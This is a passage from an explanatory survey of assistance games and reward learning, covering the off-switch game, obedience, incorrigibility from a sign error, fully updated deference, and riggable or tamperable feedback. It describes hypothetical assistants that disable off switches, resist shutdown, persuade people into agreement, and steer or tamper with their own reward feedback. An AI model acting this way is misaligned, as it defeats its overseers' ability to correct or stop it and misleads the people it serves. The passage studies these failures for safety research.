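Asking is worthwhile when this is more than the penalty for the question. Suppose the crust is ready, the person is home, and each question carries a penalty of 1. Without asking, the assistant would bake an apple pie worth 7.6 on average. The table below also shows how many bits of uncertainty each answer removes. One bit is what the assistant learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

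| Question | Expected value of the pie | Value of the question | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which filling do you want? | 10 | 2.4 | 1.30 |
| Do you want apple? | 9.4 | 1.8 | 0.97 |
| Do you want cherry? | 8.2 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Did you like last week's blueberry muffins? | 7.6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Would you paint the house blue? | 7.6 | 0 | 1.00 |

The answer to the cherry question might change the plan, but not often enough to justify asking. The muffin question is about her tastes in fruit, but it has no value because her answer would move the belief in apple to either 0.5 or 0.7, and apple remains the best guess in both cases.

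If she will answer only one yes-or-no question, the assistant should ask whether she wants apple. A learner that picks the question yielding the most bits of information will ask about the paint instead, and then bake an apple pie without knowing whether she wants one. Asking her which filling she wants raises the expected reward by 6(1 − p), where p is the probability the assistant gives to the filling it thinks most likely. If asking also reduces the reward by 1, the assistant should ask when p is below 5/6 and otherwise just bake.

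A designer could fix part of this problem within two stages by telling the learning module which tasks are coming up. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, point out that the usual two-stage methods don't do this, so the needs of the acting stage don't influence what the system asks. But even a learning module that knows the upcoming tasks has to ask about Martians before the acting stage begins or not at all, whereas a single policy can wait until somebody sees a spaceship.

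### Learning from someone who is busy

The assistant can learn without asking questions. In another of Shah's examples, it begins by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever the person is planning. Meanwhile, she starts collecting ingredients for a pie. When the assistant notices this, it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. Unlike the person in the block game, she isn't teaching the assistant.

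A two-stage system can't do this, because it has stopped learning by the time it helps in the kitchen. Shah grants that it could watch her bake a whole cake one day and help with the next one, but that only works if she bakes another. De Peuter and Kaski give the example of an architect who designs each house for a different client. The architect can't write down exactly what makes the new design good, and there is no record of her designing it before.

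They tested an assistant for such problems in simulations of planning a day trip and managing a stock of goods. It suggested actions, watched how the simulated person responded, and updated its belief about her goal. She did better with this assistant than with systems that first asked about her preferences and then made the decisions for her. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging the two stages, because the assistant also left her in charge. She could reject its bad suggestions, while a system that takes over has to be more cautious when it is unsure what she wants.

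### The game as a POMDP

Once the person's policy is fixed, only the assistant has anything left to choose. From its point of view she is part of the environment, and the game is a POMDP for a single agent. Write π_P(a_P | s, θ) for the probability that a person with reward parameter θ takes action a_P in state s, where s includes any question the assistant has just asked. The POMDP then has these parts:

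- the hidden state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s;
- the assistant chooses a_A;
- the next state is s′ with probability Σ over a_P of π_P(a_P | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_P, a_A), and θ stays the same;
- the assistant observes s′ and her action a_P;
- the expected reward is Σ over a_P of π_P(a_P | s, θ) × R(s, a_P, a_A; θ).

This differs from the reduction in the 2016 paper, where an imaginary coordinator also chose the person's policy. Solving the POMDP here gives a best response to one way the person might behave, and that response may not be part of an optimal policy pair.

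Active reward learning, in which an assistant chooses its questions and then acts on what it has learned, is a special case of an assistance game with two restrictions. The person's actions change only what the assistant knows, and the game starts with a communication phase, followed by an action phase in which she gives no more information.

Under these restrictions, the assistant's belief b can't change during the action phase. Whatever policy it follows then, its expected total reward is

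Σ over θ of b(θ) × (expected total reward if θ is true).

This equals the total it would expect from a single reward function, the average of the candidates weighted by b. So the assistant loses nothing by computing that average when the questions end and then maximising it, as a two-stage system does. The office-supplies game is close to this case, but the two items the person makes are worth something to her, so making them is not only a way to communicate.

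An ideal single policy therefore can never do worse than an ideal two-stage system with the same human model, because a single policy can include asking everything first. In the pie example, the single policy does better by 1.4.

### What the comparison leaves out

That result is about ideal policies. Shah said the paper is about whether the optimal assistant is the one we want, not how to build it. An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function the person might have and update all of them each time she does something, which is infeasible for a realistic list. Finding the best plan is hard even without this updating, as the PSPACE result of Fern and colleagues showed for a much narrower problem. A two-stage system may well work better in practice, since nobody can compute the optimal single policy. Shah still thought in the interview that AI systems should reason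 in this integrated way, but he had no plans to work on the algorithms himself.

The argument also assumes that the human model is given. De Peuter and Kaski observe that earlier assistance models, including Shah's, assume the assistant knows everything about how the person decides except her reward function. If she has a bias, such as a habit of turning down good advice, the assistant has to know about it in advance. Their assistant starts with a range of possible biases and infers her bias along with her goal, and in their simulations it did better than one that ignored biases. It still needs a model of how each possible bias affects her choices.

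### Networks that learned to ask

Neural networks can sometimes learn a workable policy through training when exact planning is too slow. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two networks together on a small grid. In most experiments, the grid had 25 squares and ten objects of two kinds, such as lemons and plums. One network played a person who knew which kind to collect, and the other played an assistant who didn't. The pair gained a point for each correct object and lost a point for each wrong one, and each game lasted ten steps. The players couldn't send messages, and the assistant got no rewards until the game ended, so it had to work out the target from the person's movements.

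In one version, each move by the person reduced the score by 0.4 points. The trained pair averaged 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for a person-network trained to play alone and 4.0 for a pair in which the assistant also knew the target. The assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. It could identify the target from a small movement by the person, or from her staying where she was. The pair averaged only 2.0 points when the assistant had no memory of earlier steps.

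In two other versions, the assistant behaved much like the kitchen assistant. When the players could see only the squares next to them, the assistant followed the person until she made a move that revealed the target, then left to collect objects by itself.

The other version had a single object in an L-shaped corridor. In half of the games the assistant already knew whether to collect it. The person couldn't tell which games these were, and moving reduced her reward by 0.1, so it made sense for her to stay put unless the assistant needed help. When the assistant didn't know, it moved into her view, which worked as a question. She then walked until she could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if she wanted it. Nobody had programmed the question or the answer. But the corridor had only eight possible set-ups, and the networks had trained on all of them, so the experiment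 can't show whether the assistant would ask sensible questions in a new situation.

Ten people then replaced the network that had played the person, in a version where the players saw images of the grid. They averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 alone, while two networks together averaged 4.6. In 12% of the games the assistant misread the person and collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the others, people did as well with it as the network had, averaging 4.7. Given these rounded averages, the misread games must have averaged only about half a point, far less than people scored alone.

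Woodward and colleagues attribute the misreadings to the networks adapting too closely to each other. In the game with limited vision, each pair tended to start in the same direction every time, but that direction varied from pair to pair. Shah explained on TalkRL that when networks train together in a cooperative game, any private convention that works with the training partner gets full reward, so nothing prepares them for a partner who doesn't share it. In a competitive game, each player learns to exploit the other's weaknesses, so both have to become robust. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

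In the Alignment Newsletter, which he edits, Shah welcomed the experiments but expected the success with real people to be limited to simple environments like these, where a person has only a few reasonable ways to behave. Training was also unreliable, and 64% of the runs with images failed even under the more stable of the two methods. The results show that a merged policy can learn to seek information, but not how much it gains by doing so, because the researchers didn't include a two-stage system for comparison.

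### What merging the stages costs

The single policy's advantage comes from how it values an action:

value of an action = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state and the next belief.

In a two-stage system, the acting module's belief never changes, so its actions can't affect what it learns. In the merged policy, an action's value depends partly on the belief it leads to, so the assistant asks about the filling, and Woodward's assistant follows the person around the grid.

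It also means that the assistant can influence the person's answer before she gives it. If it covers the counter in apples before she comes home, she may well ask for apple pie, which might be the easiest of the three to make well. As with the sour milk in the coffee example, this benefits the assistant only if her answer, rather than her real taste, decides which pie counts as the right one. The career-advice case makes this problem precise. A system that has to finish asking before it can act in the kitchen can't influence her answer this way.

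## The off switch: when an uncertain assistant accepts correction

An assistant that learns while it works will sometimes start on the wrong thing, and the person then needs to be able to stop it. A coffee maker with the fixed goal of serving coffee has a reason to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied whether an assistant that is unsure of its goal would leave its off switch enabled.

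### Act, wait or switch off

Suppose the assistant has a plan that is worth U to the person. She knows U, which takes the place of θ here, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing or disabling the switch, which earns U;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- wait, which means telling her the plan and leaving the switch working. This earns U if she lets the plan go ahead and 0 if she presses the switch.

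A rational person presses the switch only if U is negative. Waiting therefore earns max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0, so it never earns less than either of the other options. This holds for every value of U, so it also holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the most the assistant can expect if it decides by itself. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

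If a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the plan when it would have lost 10. Her answer is valuable because it can change what happens next, as with the question about the pie filling.

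The assistant gains from waiting because it is uncertain about U and her choice depends on U. If lightning sometimes struck the switch at random, waiting would earn only a fraction of the plan's expected value, and the assistant would do better to decide for itself. An assistant that is already certain of U learns nothing from her choice. It loses nothing by waiting if she never makes mistakes, but it will disable the switch if she might stop a good plan.

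### When she makes mistakes

Now suppose she decides correctly with probability p, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × p × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 10 = 10p − 4.

Acting is worth 2 points, so waiting is better only if p is above 0.6. More generally, if the assistant believes the plan is good with probability q, waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1) and acting is worth 10(2q − 1). When q is at least one half, the assistant waits only if p is greater than q, so it defers only to someone who is more likely to be right than it is.

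| Belief that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she is always right | She must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 50% of the time |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 99% |

Sometimes the assistant should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it is supposed to do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

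Adults mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, so the researchers also analysed a Boltzmann-rational person. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

advantage of waiting = σ² × (average rate at which her chance of approving rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the assistant's best guess).

The subtracted term is what the assistant would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The other term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow U. The normal distribution and the Boltzmann rule are simplifications, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of mistakes.

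A designer could protect the off switch by making the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants. This strengthens the assistant's incentive to wait but makes it less useful. In simulations, the assistant was most useful to its users when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when it had more plans to choose from.

### Listening without obeying

A very confident assistant will stop deferring to a person even if her answers are rarely wrong. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows this with Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking is worth 10 and asking a perfectly reliable person is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking her is worth 40.5. Asking then gains at most 0.5, so the assistant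 will book without asking if her answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. An answer could be wrong because the assistant misheard her, or because she was lying or deceiving herself.

Suppose 2% of answers are wrong and she refuses the hotel. The assistant now thinks there is an 84% chance that she doesn't want it. But the hotel is worth 45 on average if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't, so the expected value of booking is still about 2.8. If the assistant could ask her and then decide for itself, it would have no reason to avoid asking, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

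The comparison with the value of information gives only limited support to the claim that an uncertain assistant will accept an off switch. A well-designed decision-maker never expects to lose by receiving free information, but accepting an off switch also requires it to give up an option. Neth adds that a decision-maker may avoid even free information, for example if it gives extra weight to the worst outcome or is unsure whether it will update its beliefs correctly.

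Neth accepts that an assistant should ignore a person when it has good reason to think she has misspoken, provided its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify a person's preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard.

### How much obedience to ask for

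*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated version of the problem. In each round, the person orders the assistant to take one of several actions, and the assistant decides whether to obey. The paper proves that the best possible assistant obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she isn't, an assistant that infers her preferences from her orders can serve her better by sometimes disobeying, for example when a child accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual.

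That proof assumes the assistant has the right model of her. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, her reward was a weighted sum of features of each action, and the assistant had to learn the weights. When its model left out some features she cared about, as the coffee machine's left out her calorie budget, it could do worse than an assistant that blindly obeyed.

Sometimes no choice of weights can explain a person's order. If a coffee maker's reward model distinguishes three cups only by size, and reward in that model can only rise or fall steadily with size, it can never rate the medium cup above both of the others, even if the person keeps ordering it because it fits her car's cup holder.

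Extra features did much less harm than missing ones. An assistant that considered irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but it eventually learned to ignore them and did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also tested a way to detect missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if it had seen no others. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. With this check, the assistant did better when features were missing and no worse when they weren't. The check works for an assistant that ignores its prior and picks the weights that make her orders most probable, because such an assistant nearly always obeys a first order if its list of features is complete.

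On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell said that whether an assistant should calculate when to defer depends on how well its designers have identified the relevant features. Designers may know these features well enough for a self-driving car. For less familiar tasks, he would have the assistant simply defer for a long initial period.

### A sign error

The off switch is most needed when the assistant's design is flawed. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a single programming error makes the assistant ignore the switch.

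The assistant can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers have mistyped a sign, and the assistant calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which comes to 2 or 54. It then chooses the risky plan whatever the person orders. In half of these cases θ is 1, so she loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which reduces her expected reward by 2.5. Even if she earned the maximum of 2 in the other 95%, her expected reward would still be −0.6.

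An off switch doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty assistant expects at least 2 from carrying on. The person's order to stop gives it information about θ, but stopping isn't better under any value of θ it considers. The assistant may therefore understand the order perfectly and still ignore it, unlike the literal assistant in the block game, which the person couldn't correct because it misread her action.

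A hard-coded switch solves the problem because it shuts the assistant down whatever the assistant has calculated. The person orders the safe plan and presses the switch if the assistant starts on the risky one. She then gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the program is correct and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

But the hard-coded switch fails if the faulty assistant can find a route to the risky plan that avoids the switch. Carey considers rewarding the assistant for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a working assistant will shut itself down, and the person gets nothing useful from it. If the reward equals what the assistant would have received by continuing, it gains nothing by resisting once it reaches the switch. It will then stay within reach of the switch if the detour would lose it even a little reward, but it will take the detour if doing so brings a small benefit,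 perhaps because it can use parts of the switch for something else.

A defender of assistance games could reply that the assistant should also be uncertain about its own formula. If it gave some probability to a sign error, the person's order to stop would again be informative. Carey answers that the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is infeasible. Programmers would have to use approximations, which could also have bugs.

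The ten-order check can fail in the same way. If a bug makes the assistant treat a better action and a worse one as the same, it will seem to predict her orders perfectly, pass the check, and keep choosing the worse action. Carey therefore wants a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program is wrong. He also wants the assistant to have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could probably be described as an assistance game.

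### When there is nothing left to learn

Even a correctly programmed assistant has less reason to defer as it learns. In the table above, the gain from waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide falls from 5 points to 0.1 as the assistant's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an assistant that can foresee this may resist shutdown long before it has finished learning.

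In Arbital's example, an AI thinks that one of three goals is right. It starts pursuing one, sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, and concludes that it chose wrongly. It can't tell which of the other two is right, and a compromise would serve both badly. Letting the programmers shut it down and pursue their own goal seems better, even if they are less capable. But it could also avoid shutdown, find out from them which goal is right, and pursue that goal more effectively than they could.

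The earlier calculation changes if the assistant can instead disable the switch, study the person for a week, and then judge the plan correctly with probability r. This option is worth 10r − 4, so the assistant prefers it to waiting whenever r is greater than p. If she is right 90% of the time and the assistant expects to reach 95%, disabling the switch is worth 5.5 and waiting is worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this incentive can arise if the assistant has sources of information other than her decision about the switch.

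Russell debated the objection with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself a plan, and that the assistant should ask before carrying it out unless the plan is certain to be harmless. He also argued that the AI in the objection ends up certain of a terrible goal only because its prior ruled out the right one. If the prior were wrong by so little that people still got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without help.

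Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen while it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would have led the AI far from human values by then, and that the AI would refuse to let anyone correct the rule.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether the AI's model of human preferences could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. If it couldn't, there is less reason to worry about the loss of deference. Hadfield-Menell similarly said on AXRP that an assistant that has truly resolved its uncertainty through correct inference doesn't need an off switch. He added that people's preferences may drift, which would leave the assistant with more to learn, and that building systems that end up as fully rational agents is probably a mistake.

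Fully updated deference is therefore most dangerous when combined with an error like the one Carey describes. An assistant that expects to become confident later may already have a reason to disable the switch, so designers cannot count on noticing the error while the assistant is still unsure and willing to accept correction.

### What the person doesn't know

In the original game, the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant with private information may bypass the switch even when the person is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

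In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

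If the assistant always waits, she knows only the version. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. Their average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. This raises the average to 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

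If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision every time. The assistant could then always wait, and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is optimal if she knows everything the assistant knows, even when neither of them knows everything relevant. If the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to wait.

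Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best policy is to always wait if she can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking and waiting with the other, so that she can again infer the type from a request. Their average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, but she loses the chance to stop the assistant in half the cases. Letting the assistant send her a limited number of messages can also make it wait less often.

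Garber and colleagues argue that a person may still want the chance to intervene when a policy gives her the highest possible payoff, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what she cares about. In the original file example, requiring the assistant to always wait would reduce the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. The researchers constructed their examples to prove what is possible, and they leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

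### Manipulating the answer

In all these games, the assistant values the person's choice only as information, so it has some reason to protect that choice from its own influence. Suppose it can't disable the switch in the first example, but it can present its plan so persuasively that she always agrees. Waiting is then worth 2, the same as acting without her. If her judgement is otherwise perfect, the assistant can expect 4 points less from persuading her than from describing the plan fairly. If she is right 70% of the time and a clearer explanation would raise this to 90%, giving the explanation adds 2 points to the expected score.

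But if she is right only half the time, a fair description is worth 1 and persuasion is still worth 2. The assistant will manipulate her whenever p is below 0.6, the same range in which it would disable the switch if it could. So making the switch impossible to disable isn't enough to keep her in control. The assistant may also prefer to leave her less informed if she doesn't account for what she can infer from its request. Hidden information comes up again in the software-installation case.

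These calculations assume that U is fixed before the assistant says anything. Neth points out that a proposal might also change what she wants, and that the assistant might then have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. The off switch would not protect against this, because she might no longer want to press it.

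## Career advice from two parents: when an agent can steer what it learns

In many learning systems, the designers choose a rule that turns people's feedback into a goal. The goal is whatever the rule produces, rather than a hidden quantity like the U of the off-switch game. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how an agent behaves when it knows the rule and can affect the feedback.

The main example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so a child who hears "banker" earns a reward of 10 and one who hears "doctor" earns 1. The child is the agent, and before choosing which parent to ask, it already has beliefs about what each would say.

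### Three sets of beliefs about the parents

A history h is the full list of the agent's actions and observations, such as "ask the mother, hear 'banker'". A learning process ρ assigns each complete history a probability P(R | h, ρ) for every candidate reward function R. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ over h of P(h | π) × Σ over R of P(R | h, ρ) × R(h).

The same history therefore determines both what the agent achieves and which reward function measures the achievement.

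e(h) is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same under every policy, and riggable otherwise. With two candidates, unriggable means the agent can't change the probability of ending up with "banker".

Uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. Let μ be the environment, which in this example consists of the answers the two parents would give. In an uninfluenceable process, the environment alone fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

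P(R | h, ρ) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can choose what evidence to collect, but it can't expect the evidence to move its belief in a particular direction.

The child's rule is always the same, yet it falls into a different class depending on what the child believes:

| Belief about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
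|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, each 50–50 | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| She will say "banker", he will say "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns something that was true before it asked. If the child knows they disagree, asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child picks its own career by choosing which parent to ask.

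In the independent case, the parents would disagree half the time, and then the child's choice of parent decides the career. The case looks harmless because the child has no reason to prefer either parent, but in those cases of disagreement no fact about the environment could be the right answer. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain of "banker" after asking her and of "doctor" after asking him, so the same environment would have to make both answers correct.

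This case also depends on the exact probabilities. If the mother is 60% likely to say "banker" and the father 50%, asking her is worth 6.4 and asking him 5.5, so the process is riggable.

### Looking for the parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues then put the agent on a grid of 12 squares. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Some money, worth 10 under the banker reward, is one step north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward, is one step south. The agent loses 0.1 for every step. It can also skip the parents, and its reward under the rule is then an equal mixture of the two.

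To measure mistakes, the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared the ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, whose reward function is whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her, even if it never does.

| Belief about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says "banker", he says "doctor" | asks her, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
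| Both say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | asks him, does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree | asks him, does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, both agents know that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The ordinary agent goes to hear her answer first, because until then the rule assigns the money a value of only 5. It takes five steps instead of one, though it learns nothing new from the answer.

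When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent has a reason not to ask. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks neither parent, it keeps half its weight on the banker reward and expects 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 from the money. The learning process is riggable because the agent can choose not to ask. In the one-question version of the game, where the agent has to ask a parent, the same belief would make the process uninfluenceable.

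When the parents' answers are independent, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects a reward of 9.7 half the time and 0.7 the other half. But the mother disagrees with him half the time, and then the agent fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its true average reward is 0.25 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If the parents are known to agree, asking the father does no harm, and the counterfactual agent asks him too, because it can infer the mother's answer from his.

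The figure of 2.45 depends on which parent the researchers stipulated was right. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary agent would have been right every time. "Ask a parent" didn't specify which parent counts, so the agent asked the closer one.

All of these values can be worked out by hand. In the experiment, Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, finds the same policies over many episodes, although nobody programmed the agent to avoid questions.

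### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays White and gets a reward of 1 if White wins, and if it lands tails, the agent plays Black and gets the same reward if Black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two goals without swapping the sides.

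The agent has a 50% chance of wanting White to win whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent always wants its opponent to win, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The agent therefore swaps, because it can lose every game by resigning but might win only half its games against an equally strong player.

Unriggability fixes how often each goal comes up, but not in which situations. The chess agent leaves those frequencies unchanged and pairs each goal with the side that makes it easy.

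Uninfluenceability seems to exclude this, because if the coin is going to land heads, that would have to make both goals correct, one with the swap and one without. However, Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggability and uninfluenceability are equivalent for the agent's behaviour when the set of possible environments is large enough, as the set of all deterministic environments always is. For any unriggable process, there is then an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal policy.

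For the parents with independent answers, the construction assigns these reward functions:

| Mother would say | Father would say | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| banker | banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| banker | doctor | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| doctor | banker | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| doctor | doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

If the mother says "banker", the top two rows are equally likely, and their average is the banker reward. The same holds for the other answers. So the process now depends only on facts about the environment, but nobody would choose these reward functions. For example, when both parents favour banking, the agent loses reward for any success as a doctor.

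The construction also works for the chess game if "how the coin lands after a swap" and "how it lands without one" count as separate facts. The process is then uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps and resigns. Almost any facts will satisfy the definition, so a designer has to check which ones the learning process tracks.

The definition also doesn't restrict how the agent pursues a goal after learning it. Suppose both parents would truthfully answer that the child should make them proud. The child can't influence that answer, but it can still lie about its exam results to make them proud.

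### Accepting less of everything

A riggable process can make an agent choose an option that is worse by every standard it might end up with. Take the parents who are known to differ, and subtract 1 from the reward for asking the mother:

| | Under the banker reward | Under the doctor reward | Reward function the answer selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor |

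Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the agent asks the mother because it compares the 9 in her row with the 1 in his. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means that under every candidate reward function, every possible outcome of the chosen policy scores lower than every possible outcome of some other policy. The trip across the grid was another instance, since going straight north would have saved 0.4 under either reward function.

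They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent do this. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages, and it leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

If the process is unriggable, the agent maximises an average of the candidate reward functions, and its actions can't shift that average. An option that is better on every candidate is also better on the average, so the agent takes it.

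For the other direction, suppose the process is riggable. Then at some point two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Relabel them so that they have these values:

| | After a | After a′ |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 2 |
| R₂ | −1 | 0 |

If the agent takes action a, it learns the reward function R₁ and gets a reward of 1. If it takes action a′, it learns R₂ and gets a reward of 0. The agent therefore takes a, even though a′ earns 1 more than a under either reward function.

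The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable agent makes such a sacrifice with the rewards it actually has. In the original example, the agent gives up nothing by asking the mother. But whether a riggable agent behaves sensibly depends on its particular rewards, and people use reward learning because they don't know the right rewards in advance.

### An expert and a fool

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of steering "feedback tampering". In one imagined example, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife, then asks whether she wants rocks or diamonds.

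In their grid example, rocks and diamonds are each worth either +1 or −1 to the person, at random. An expert tells the agent the correct values. A fool, who is happy with anything, says that both are worth +1. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and leave walking out of the calculation. If the agent asks the expert, it collects only the items worth +1 and earns 1 on average. If it asks the fool, it collects both and counts a reward of 2, though together they are worth 0 to the person on average. An agent that takes feedback at face value will therefore ask the fool, because it expects a higher reward.

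Having the agent evaluate every plan by its current estimate of the reward is a possible remedy, but it can backfire. If the agent foresees that new feedback will change what it does later, it tries to prevent the change. In a version where the expert and the fool chase the agent to give their feedback, it runs away from both.

Everitt and colleagues prefer an agent that plans as though its estimate will never change, much like the acting module that spiced the pie crust. This agent has no reason to seek out the fool or avoid the expert, but it also has no reason to preserve the person's ability to give feedback and may destroy it by accident.

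Another remedy is to treat feedback as evidence about a reward that is already fixed, as the assistant in an assistance game does. An agent that knows the fool always gives the same answer would learn nothing by asking him, so it doesn't ask. For this to work, the designer must specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible reward and in each situation, including situations the agent has tampered with. The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience because it never observes the true reward. If the designer makes the fool as credible as the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers. The puzzle of cake and death examines how far a fixed hidden reward protects against steering.

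### What someone would have written

A counterfactual learning process avoids some of this work. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with three instructions to a new agent:

- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The agent can't influence this.
- Maximise the reward that someone will write in it an hour from now. This is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.
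- Maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched you on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so tells it nothing about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

The last instruction generalises to any learning process ρ. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent's reward function is the one that ρ would have produced under that policy:

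P(R | μ) = Σ over h of P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

Since the right-hand side depends only on the environment, the new process is uninfluenceable even if ρ was riggable. For the coffee maker that let the milk go sour, the default policy could be to keep the milk fresh and make whatever the user orders. The machine could still spoil the milk, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because what the user would have ordered with fresh milk would determine its goal.

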